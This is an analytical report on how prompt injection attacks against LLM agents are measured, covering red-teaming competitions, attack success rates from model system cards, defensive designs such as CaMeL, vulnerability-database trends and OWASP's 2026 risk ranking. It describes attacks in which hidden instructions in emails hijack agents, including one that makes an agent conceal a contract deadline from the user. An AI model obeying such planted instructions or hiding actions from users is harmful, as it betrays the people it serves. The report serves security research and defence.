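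The testers developed the new attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% does not come from tailoring an attack to one task. The attacks also worked in the other three settings. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the setting an agent works in.

A 2026 study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found a similar gap. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that ready-made attacks on AgentDojo worked less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against small models the researchers had hardened with a system called PIPETTE. Attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 selected scenarios. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks worked in them on an unprotected model, so the two figures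 do not cover the same tasks.

The same study gives a reason to be skeptical when developers cite the thousands of attacks they have tested against. The researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a different tool. Attacks that neither copy had seen hijacked, at worst, 19 of 40 scenarios for the copy trained on more attacks and 11 of 40 for the other. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since both tools tended to reword a trick that had already worked. The sample is small, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

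### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Public competitions can attract far more attackers than a government team has. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran what *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes as the largest such competition to that date, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of these made an agent break its rules. Participants succeeded against every model on every type of forbidden behaviour.

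The competition's overall success rate of 12.7% is a share of user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts. The success rate per attempt was about 3.4%. Per session, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, which is a concern for agents built to read other people's documents.

The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. The attacks produced violations for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours on the first try, depending on the model, and for nearly 100% within ten tries on most models. These rates are higher than in the competition because the organisers kept only attacks that had already worked.

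A later Gray Swan competition used only indirect injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also gave the user no sign of it. In one, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

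The overall rate was about 3.2%, close to the 3.4% of the year before, but this doesn't show that security stayed the same, because the later competition required concealment, excluded direct attacks, removed duplicates and tested different models.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and models' scores on a science test, and it could easily be due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that comparative tests could therefore help organisations choose a model. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among those tested, helped analyse the competition. As a safeguard, the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

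The competition also suggests that criminals may not have to write a new injection for every company. The 44 attacks in the follow-up test that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, with small wording changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. But participants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal would usually have to find that out, and the competition did not measure how much work that takes.

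### Whether newer models resist attacks better

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lets readers compare it with the earlier Opus 4.8 on the same scenarios. The percentages in the table are shares of attempts, and the brackets show how many scenarios attackers broke at least once. Both models wrote out their reasoning before acting. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in the browser.

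| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Without safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell 8- to 13-fold. The improvement in coding looks smaller when counted by scenario, because a patient attacker could still break 13 of the 40 scenarios, down from 23.

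Some of the fall may come from the test itself. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker was refined against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. A new model can resist attacks developed for its predecessors but still be vulnerable to attacks made for it, as CAISI found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier system cards included a bounty programme in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the programme for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic published its card.

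Comparing different cards is even riskier. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a coding test. The 7.03% figure for Opus 4.8 might mean that the newer model was worse, or that the attacker had improved. On a graphical interface, a single attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same model can therefore look almost invulnerable in one setting and very weak in another. VentureBeat praised the Opus 4.8 card for reporting results by setting, which other developers' cards did not do.

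Anthropic also compared models from several developers on 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 5.5% on Opus 4.8 and 16.5% on Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's models hardly improved between generations: the rate was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the GPT-5.6 family. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference gave its own models no obvious advantage. However, Anthropic competes with the other developers and chose to publish these results.

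Google's models appear to have become more resistant to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the collection included attacks that had already succeeded against the older model but none developed on the newer one.

In Gray Swan's tracker from late 2026, Google's models resisted attacks best. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Models whose weights anyone can download did far worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure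 of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself, but it also sells security testing to developers and built some of the tracker's tests with Nvidia.

Other current figures are not on the same scale. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, writes that OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness for that model. If this second-hand figure is right and refers to single tries, the failure rate is 2.87% per try, and the chance of at least one failure in 15 independent tries could be about 35%. The 2.87% is therefore not comparable with Gemini's 2.3%. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, calls its benchmark the only known one to record successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which seems to conflict with the 2.5% in Gray Swan's tracker.

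The best commercial models have probably become harder to hijack, because models from more than one developer have improved on several tests. But progress is uneven, even within one company. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks worked 29.7% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time on its Claude Sonnet 5, although both were current models.

### Whether the flaw can be removed

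Falling attack success rates have revived the argument over whether developers can solve prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the 0% rate in Anthropic's browser test with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

The NCSC points out that an LLM, unlike a database, has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that prompt injection may therefore never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. Filtering out known phrases isn't enough, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

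SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, when many unprotected websites used databases. They became rare after programmers adopted safer defaults. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, fears that prompt injection attacks could become similarly common as companies build LLMs into most of their software, with no equally effective fix to stop them.

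This argument is about what can be guaranteed, while the tests measure how often attacks succeed. A model with no internal boundary between instructions and data could still fall for only one attack in a million, and a score of 0% does not prove that a boundary exists. Opus 5 with safeguards withstood attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. If attackers could actually break one scenario in 43, a random sample of 129 would still show no failures about 5% of the time. The scenarios also included only attacks that someone had already thought of.

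The practical disagreement is therefore about how much remaining risk an organisation can accept. A one-in-a-thousand failure rate may be tolerable for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can empty a bank account. David C advises that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Designs that separate instructions from data

Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and limit what they can gain. David C recommends safeguards that don't rely on an LLM's judgement, and repeats a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while processing someone's text, an LLM should have no more privileges than that person. While reading a stranger's email, a company's assistant could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

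CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, implements a version of this idea in software. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. One LLM reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second LLM reads the untrusted material but has no access to tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before every action.

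Suppose a user tells the email assistant to send a contract to the address in a client's message. The planning model writes the steps without seeing the message, and the reading model extracts the address. If an attacker's text substitutes another address, the program has a record that the address came from an untrusted email, and a rule can stop the contract from going there. An instruction in the email to delete the mailbox has no effect, because the model that reads it can't delete anything.

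In AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with what *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls "comparable task performance", though the paper gives no figure. Some loss of usefulness seems built into the design. If a user says "do whatever the client asks", the instructions are in the client's email, and a system that refuses to take instructions from emails can't fully obey. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules strict enough to stop every suspicious transfer will stop some legitimate ones. Despite the separation, an attacker could still corrupt the text itself, for example with an email that causes the reading model to give the user a summary with the wrong deadline.

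Filters that remove suspicious content interfere more visibly with an agent's work. In tests that Help Net Security describes, a detection tool called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks of one kind than PIPETTE, which trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. But PromptGuard removed the whole email or document along with the injection, and the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. A test that reported only blocked attacks would still have ranked PromptGuard first. After PIPETTE training, one model completed 64.95% of tasks that involved no attack, up from 61.86% before.

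Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which fall somewhere between filtering and redesign, combine a detector for incoming injections with a second model that blocks dangerous actions. In the browser test, they cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, while switching to Opus 5 without safeguards cut it only to 3.70%. A company with an old model may therefore gain more from better software around it than from an upgrade. Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because they examine different things. If each missed 5% of attacks and their failures were independent, only 0.25% would pass both, but an attack that fools one model may be more likely to fool the other. The results also omit how many legitimate actions the safeguards blocked, which a buyer would need to know.

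### From laboratory rates to attacks in the world

A laboratory success rate measures how often an attack works once it has reached the agent, not how often attackers send one. Suppose a company's assistants receive 10,000 malicious emails in a year and each has a 0.2% chance of working, so the company can expect 20 successful attacks. If it then buys a model that is fooled one-tenth as often, but attackers send ten times as many emails, it can still expect 20 successful attacks a year.

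Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew so much about their targets. Anthropic adds that real attackers risk detection each time they try again. Both points suggest that ordinary criminals would do worse than the participants did. But the bound holds only for the attacks tried during the competition, and someone could devise a stronger one, as the US and British teams did when they improved on the strongest known attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants also could not adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent, as a persistent spy might.

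The tests are more useful for comparing the attacker's options. In the hypothetical mass attack on personal assistants, the criminal needed 600,000 reachable users to break even. A tenfold fall in the success rate would raise that to 6 million, which might make the criminal choose another crime. This deterrent works only where people use the better-protected systems. The current models in Gray Swan's tracker fail within 15 attacks between 2.3% and 94.3% of the time, depending on the model. A criminal who can tell which companies run the weaker models has little reason to attack the others.

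## What vulnerability databases show

Controlled tests measure how often an attack works on a model, but they don't show how many flaws exist in the LLM software people install. Vulnerability databases give a better indication because most of their entries concern products in use. Entries for LLM software have multiplied since 2024, but so have entries for all other software. Most of the work in interpreting these databases is therefore separating the increase specific to LLM software from the general increase.

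### How a flaw becomes a record

Suppose a researcher finds that an open-source library for building email assistants will run commands hidden in a message. She reports the flaw privately to the library's maintainers, who commonly get 90 days to release a fix before she publishes the details. An organisation authorised to issue CVE records then gives the flaw a number and a public description. Large software makers such as Microsoft and Oracle issue records for their own products, and GitHub issues them for open-source projects it hosts.

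The maintainers may also publish a GitHub security advisory. It lists the affected package and versions, the severity, the CVE number if there is one, and usually a CWE label for the type of coding mistake. The library in this example might get CWE-78, which means that outside text can reach the operating system as a command. The same label would fit a flaw in a program unrelated to LLMs.

### What GitHub's advisories contain

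GitHub's advisories have no field that marks a flaw as involving an LLM. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) therefore searched the advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages, then read each package's documentation to see what the package was for.

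An LLM was essential to the purpose of 84 packages, which had 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools that developers often use alongside LLMs, such as databases. The other 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had little to do with LLMs, so about one in eight of the advisories found was irrelevant. The search would also have missed any relevant advisories that used none of the chosen words, and there is no way to tell how many it missed.

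About 65% of the advisories carried a high or critical severity rating. When the researchers collected the data, about a fifth had no fix.

Two of the researchers then independently read 100 advisories, drawn at random from the 260 in the first two groups, and labeled them with risks from OWASP's list. They gave 37 advisories more than one label, so the figures add up to more than 100.

| OWASP risk | What it covers | Advisories |
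|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised or vulnerable models, data, tools and other components | 44 |
| Excessive agency | An LLM with too much autonomy or too many permissions | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input that manipulates the LLM | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of private data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts resources or money | 17 |
| Improper output handling | Software that trusts the LLM's output without checking it | 12 |
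| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training or reference data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how the system stores and searches text | 1 |

OWASP's supply-chain category includes ordinary programming mistakes in components that other LLM software relies on, so not all 44 cases in it involve tampering. The most common code weakness among them was command injection, followed by failure to authenticate users, and both can be accidental.

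Prompt injection tops OWASP's list, but if the sample is representative, it played a part in only about 47 of the 260 advisories, give or take 15. Of the 18 sampled cases that involved it, 13 also involved excessive agency, improper output handling or both. In a typical attack, the attacker's text changes the request the LLM sends to a tool, the software passes the request on unchecked, and the tool runs it. A developer could stop such an attack by checking the request or restricting the tool, even if the LLM remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

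Shifat and colleagues found no new type of code weakness specific to LLM systems. Code injection was the most common weakness, appearing in 24 of the 295 advisories. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds an object from a file that may contain harmful code, appeared in 22 each. Programmers have long known about all of these mistakes, so existing secure-coding rules and scanning tools already address much of what goes wrong in LLM software.

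The finding is narrow because advisories mostly describe defects that a maintainer can locate in a package and fix. One advisory in the study concerned spacy-llm, a language-processing package in which an attacker could run code through a prompt template. Its label, code injection, is correct but omits the role of prompts and model output in the attack. If a model follows instructions in a stranger's email and no code is faulty, there may be no defect for an advisory to describe.

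### The peak of 2021

An earlier study shows how much one package can distort a count. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source LLM projects and the 482 Python packages they used, and found 890 known vulnerabilities in the packages. The yearly number of vulnerabilities rose from 78 in 2020 to a peak of 239 in 2021 and then fell, while the number of affected packages kept rising.

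TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, accounted for 200 of the 239. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues attribute the surge in TensorFlow records to Google's own systematic audits, so the highest yearly count on record was partly a result of closer inspection. The fall that followed doesn't show that LLM software as a whole became safer, because most of the peak came from one package.

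The number of affected packages is a steadier measure, since an audit of one package can raise it by only one. It kept rising, which suggests that the problem was spreading to more components, although wider scrutiny would also raise the count.

Counts for recent years are also incomplete. Half of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues studied went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected version was released, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. If the same delay applied to a package released in January 2024, half of the flaws in that release would still be undisclosed in September 2028. AI tools that search code for flaws may shorten this delay, but more records would then appear sooner even if programmers made no more mistakes.

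Many of the 890 flaws also have little to do with language models. TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server-administration tool Ansible together account for 71% of them. Of the 33 projects that specified which versions of their components to use, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. That is poor practice, but an attacker would still have to find a way to reach the flaw through the project.

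### The doubling of all CVE records in 2026

Any count of LLM-related records for 2026 has to be compared with the sharp rise in vulnerability records of every kind. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, or 2.26 times as many. The monthly figure rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Three of the six researchers are affiliated with NIST, and the paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

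These figures cover all software, including operating systems, browsers and business programs. Vulnerabilities of every class increased, so the rise is not evidence of anything specific to LLMs. Six issuers accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, the security company VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Google's Chrome and Microsoft.

One likely cause is that people now use LLMs to search code for flaws. Records that list an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. They made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026, but most records don't list the finder's tools, so the true share is probably higher. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those issued by third parties rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the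 most from the new tools so far.

Some of the rise comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their cataloguing and added records for old flaws. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention. The 66,000 forecast was for all of 2026, but the actual count had exceeded it by more than a third by the end of October.

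### Whether attacks followed

Lbath and colleagues compared the date of each CVE record with the date CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median gap was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were added on or before the day of the record. That share showed no trend, although one might expect attacks to come sooner and in greater numbers as more published flaws give attackers more to choose from.

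This result counts only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their record, so that recent flaws can be compared with older ones, which have had longer to attract attackers. The 2026 data end with records from mid-July and omit the months when the number of records grew most.

According to VulnCheck figures reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026), the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue, and with medians this long, its count must include flaws exploited long after publication.

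Such a median can fall even if attackers exploit no flaw sooner. Suppose that attackers exploit five flaws after 2, 4, 100, 150 and 400 days. The median is 100 days for all five flaws and 3 days for those exploited within 90 days. If the next year is identical except that nobody exploits the last flaw, the first median drops to 52 days and the second stays at 3. VulnCheck's other figures fit this explanation. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days held steady at roughly 200, and the share exploited by the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%.

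The number of exploited vulnerabilities has grown much more slowly than the number published. The Next Web (2026) reports that VulnCheck logged 495 known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published CVEs rose 45%. The ratio of exploited to published vulnerabilities therefore fell by about a quarter. A forecast of attacks based on the growth in CVEs would have been far too high, at least in the short run.

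Both catalogues depend on someone noticing an attack and tracing it to a recorded flaw. They also count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers used against ten thousand companies counts once. Attackers could exploit the same few flaws much more often without changing either figure.

### Correcting for overall growth

A simple correction is to divide the growth in LLM-related records by the growth in all records:

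corrected growth = growth in LLM-related records ÷ growth in all records

If LLM-related records had tripled from 300 to 900 between January–October 2025 and the same months of 2026, their share of all records would have grown by only a third, from 0.76% to 1.00%, because the total number of records grew 2.26-fold (3 / 2.26 = 1.33).

The correction accounts for only two of the four quantities that determine how many flaws get recorded, the share found and the share reported, and only to the extent that both changed equally for all software. It would cancel out a doubling in researchers' ability to find flaws everywhere, but not any extra attention they paid to LLM software. That extra attention would stay in the corrected figure and look like declining security, as would any growth in the number of LLM products beyond the growth in software generally.

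The correction can also be too large. If a tenth of the 2026 records were old flaws that GitHub and VulnCheck had only just catalogued, and none of these concerned LLMs, the growth in other records would be 2.04 rather than 2.26, and the corrected rise in the example would be 1.47. For open-source LLM packages, a better baseline might be the growth in GitHub advisories for comparable packages, because the same organisation would have handled both sets.

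### Applying the correction to real counts

Two groups have published their methods and their counts for both 2024 and 2025. For *Patch, track, repeat*, Cisco's security research team, Talos, searched CVE records for words such as "Ollama", "ChatGPT" and "prompt injection". At Trend Micro, Girnus and colleagues also began with keywords but had an LLM check the matches. They put the growth in all CVE records from 2024 to 2025 at 17.9%, which is the figure used for the last column of the table.

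| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Corrected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, AI-related | 168 | 330 | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| Trend Micro, all AI-related | 1,583 | 2,130 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Trend Micro, LLM tools and applications | 419 | 756 | 1.80 | 1.53 |
| Trend Micro, agentic AI | 74 | 263 | 3.55 | 3.01 |

The broad Trend Micro count is a poor guide to LLM vulnerabilities, because more than half of the AI-related records it found from 2018 to 2025 concern graphics processors and other hardware. The narrower counts agree fairly well. LLM software's share of all CVE records grew by a half to two thirds, and the share that concerned agents tripled, though from a small base. This is reasonable evidence that the 2025 rise in LLM-related records was not just part of the general rise in CVE records. We can't infer from it that the average LLM product became less safe, because new products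 were appearing quickly and nobody has counted them.

The size of the problem is much less certain than its direction. The security company Wallarm counted 2,185 AI-related vulnerabilities for 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Surfaces Higher Correlation Between API and AI Security* (2026). That is very close to Trend Micro's 2,130 and more than six times the Talos figure. Although Wallarm's and Trend Micro's totals are similar, Wallarm found 315 vulnerabilities involving MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, more than three times Trend Micro's 95.

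No reliable count of AI-related vulnerabilities extends to 2026. The closest is in Cisco Talos' newsletter *Don't swing at everything* (2026), which found 452 AI-related CVEs in the first half of the year. Adding "openclaw", the name of a popular AI agent, to the search brought in another 536. With close to 200 CVE records a day in total, AI-related records made up about 1.2% without OpenClaw and 2.7% with it. The share in 2024 was about 0.4%, so by mid-2026 it had grown threefold or more than sixfold, depending on whether the search included "openclaw". The newsletter's writer was considering whether to stop publishing the figure.

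If the count includes OpenClaw, that product supplies more than half of the records, much as TensorFlow did in 2021, so the total depends heavily on how closely people are examining it. Leaving it out seems wrong, though, because it is the kind of software the count is meant to cover.

Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), a press release from the Russian security company, reports a much steeper rise. It gives 935 vulnerabilities in AI and LLM services for the second quarter of 2026, ten times the number for the last quarter of 2025. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) attributes just over 200 of the quarter's CVEs to OpenClaw, but without them the rise would still be nearly eightfold. Even if the total number of vulnerability records had doubled over the same period, the rise adjusted for that growth would be about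 fourfold.

Kaspersky's figures are the strongest sign of an acceleration in 2026, but they are hard to check. The company combines CVE records with a Russian government database and GitHub advisories, and it warns that its figures for past periods may change between reports. It doesn't specify which products it counts as AI services.

Early in 2026, Trend Micro predicted between 2,800 and 3,600 AI-related CVEs for the year, a rise of 31 to 69%, and suggested that they could exceed 5% of all records. Even the upper figure would be only 4.0% of the records published by the end of October, down from 4.4% in 2025. The number of AI-related CVEs could therefore rise as much as Trend Micro predicted while their share of all records fell.

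### What the databases leave out

A provider that runs an email assistant on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Customers have nothing to install, so they don't need a record to tell them which version is safe, and the provider may never publish one. GeminiJack, the demonstrated leak from Google's workplace search, was a flaw in such a hosted service. No reliable count of unrecorded fixes seems to exist, but vulnerability databases could be missing a large number of flaws, because many of the most widely used LLM applications are hosted services.

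The databases also omit flaws that affect only one organisation. If a company gives its assistant permission to forward any document to any address, the mistake is in the company's settings and not in a product that others use. For the same reason, the databases usually exclude flaws in applications that companies build for themselves.

Some model weaknesses don't fit the CVE format. Cisco Talos warns that CVE data does not capture jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), the extraction of training data, or model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private data from a model's answers. The databases also have no equivalent of the success rates from controlled tests. A CVE record identifies a defect in certain versions of a product, but a model that obeys one hidden instruction in fifty has no single defect.

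Girnus and colleagues suggest that Western databases may also under-represent Chinese AI products. Tencent, a Chinese company, accounted for 8 of the 35 AI-related flaws that researchers submitted to Trend Micro's bug-buying programme, though 35 submissions are too few to show how large any gap is.

Even when a flaw gets a CVE record, the record may lack details that an analyst needs. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds severity scores and weakness labels to these records. Issuers can supply some of this information themselves, but the number of new records rose from about 130 a day in the first ten months of 2025 to about 547 a day in October 2026. A staff large enough to examine every record at the earlier rate would have to work roughly four times as fast to keep up.

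Many records already lacked labels before that surge. Trend Micro found 6,086 AI-related records for 2018 to 2025, but only 664 had a CWE label in its data, so its ranking of weakness types is based on 11% of the records. In Kaspersky's data on AI tools, "undetermined" has been the most common weakness type in every quarter since the start of 2025. Neither company shows how many of the missing labels are due to delays at the NVD and how many to issuers who left the field empty.

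Trend Micro reports that nearly half of AI vulnerabilities with a severity score are high or critical. That is 1,593 of 3,257 scored records, but another 2,829 records have no score. The share of all records that are high or critical could therefore be anywhere from 26%, if none of the unscored flaws are that serious, to 73%, if all of them are.

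## What incident counts and monitoring of live systems show

A vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has attacked them, so researchers measure how often people attack LLM applications by collecting incident reports or monitoring live systems for attempts. OWASP (2026), the non-profit foundation behind the best-known community list of LLM risks, published its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* on 3 August. This is the first edition to take incident reports into account, and the reports conflict with the judgement of OWASP's experts about the risk at the top of the list.

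### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied on votes from hundreds of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the classifiers to sort.

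The votes count for three quarters of the final ranking and the records for one quarter. The project leaders, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The two sources agreed on some risks but differed widely on others.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | How votes and records compare |
|---|---|---|---|
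| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the votes, outside the top ten in the records |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | In agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | High in both |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Rose mainly because of the votes |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the votes, near the top of the records |

A simple weighted average of the two placings would probably not have put prompt injection first. It came first in the votes and eleventh in the records, so it would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. A risk that came second in both, as sensitive information disclosure seems to have done, would score 2. The votes still put prompt injection first, perhaps because OWASP used vote totals in which it led by a wide margin, or grouped the risks into broad tiers.

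OWASP calls the records real-world incidents, but those from vulnerability databases show only that a flaw existed. Each record also counts once, whether it describes a researcher's demonstration or a compromised package that thousands of people downloaded.

Other records describe real harm but involve no attacker. OWASP's definition of misinformation, for example, includes cases where a person or another program acts on a model's wrong answer. Mend.io, which sells software-checking tools, concludes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. However, the number of records in a category shows only how often people reported a failure, not how much it cost.

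The same problem affects excessive agency (too much autonomy or too many permissions). This category includes agents that delete the wrong files because they misinterpreted a request, as well as agents that an attacker hijacked. The category's rise from sixth to third is good evidence that practitioners worry more about agents than they did a year earlier, but much weaker evidence that attacks on agents have increased. Rankings are also relative, so a risk can rise because another one fell.

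### Why the records contain so few injections

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which security teams fight the attacks so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). A sceptic could answer that few injections appear because few people attempt them, and that practitioners overrate the threat.

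The number of injections on record depends on four things:

recorded injections = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share labelled as injections

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and 1% succeed. If victims notice a fifth of the successes and the people filing the reports label a quarter of those as prompt injection, the public record will show five incidents. It will also show five if attackers make only 100 attempts, 10% succeed, victims notice half of the successes, and every report is labeled correctly. The public record is the same in both cases, although the threat is serious in the first and small in the second.

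The formula also suggests a third explanation, that injections succeed but go unnoticed or appear under other names. Each of the three explanations predicts different findings for an investigator looking inside companies.

| Explanation | In well-defended applications | In poorly defended applications |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Many attempts, few successes | Many attempts, many successes |
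| Practitioners overrate the threat | Few attempts | Few attempts |
| Injections go unnoticed or get other labels | Some successes, recorded as leaks or errors if at all | More successes, recorded in the same way |

To choose between the first two, an investigator would need the number of attempted and successful injections per million requests, from similar applications with and without a given safeguard. The companies that run models and sell filters are best placed to collect those figures. For the third, an investigator would only need to draw a random sample of the records OWASP filed under disclosure or excessive agency and work out how each case began.

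The defence effect is probably not the whole explanation, because protection is very uneven, as Gray Swan's tracker showed. If attackers were trying hard everywhere, companies with weak models should be having many incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are improving at detecting them. If he is right, successful injections should be getting more common.

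OWASP could reply that good defences don't have to stop the injection. Its main recommendation is to build the system so that a successful injection causes no serious harm. For example, an assistant might follow a hidden instruction to forward a contract to an outside address, but have no permission to send mail outside the company. The injection has succeeded without causing an incident, and the company might never report it.

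Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high in the records, so effort alone can't explain why indirect injection is nearly absent from them. Accidents may explain part of the difference. Employees can expose data just by typing it into a chatbot, while an indirect injection requires someone to plant an instruction.

The third explanation has better evidence, some of it from the structure of OWASP's own list. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in OWASP's document that has three rings. Prompt injection, supply-chain compromise and poisoning are in the outer ring, as ways into a system. The middle ring contains excessive agency and three other weaknesses that make an attack worse. Disclosure, misinformation and unbounded consumption are at the centre, as the final damage.

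A hidden instruction in an email could make an assistant with excessive permissions send out a customer file. This attack starts with prompt injection, exploits excessive agency and results in disclosure. If a classifier assigns each record to only one category based on the damage, it will count this case as disclosure, not prompt injection.

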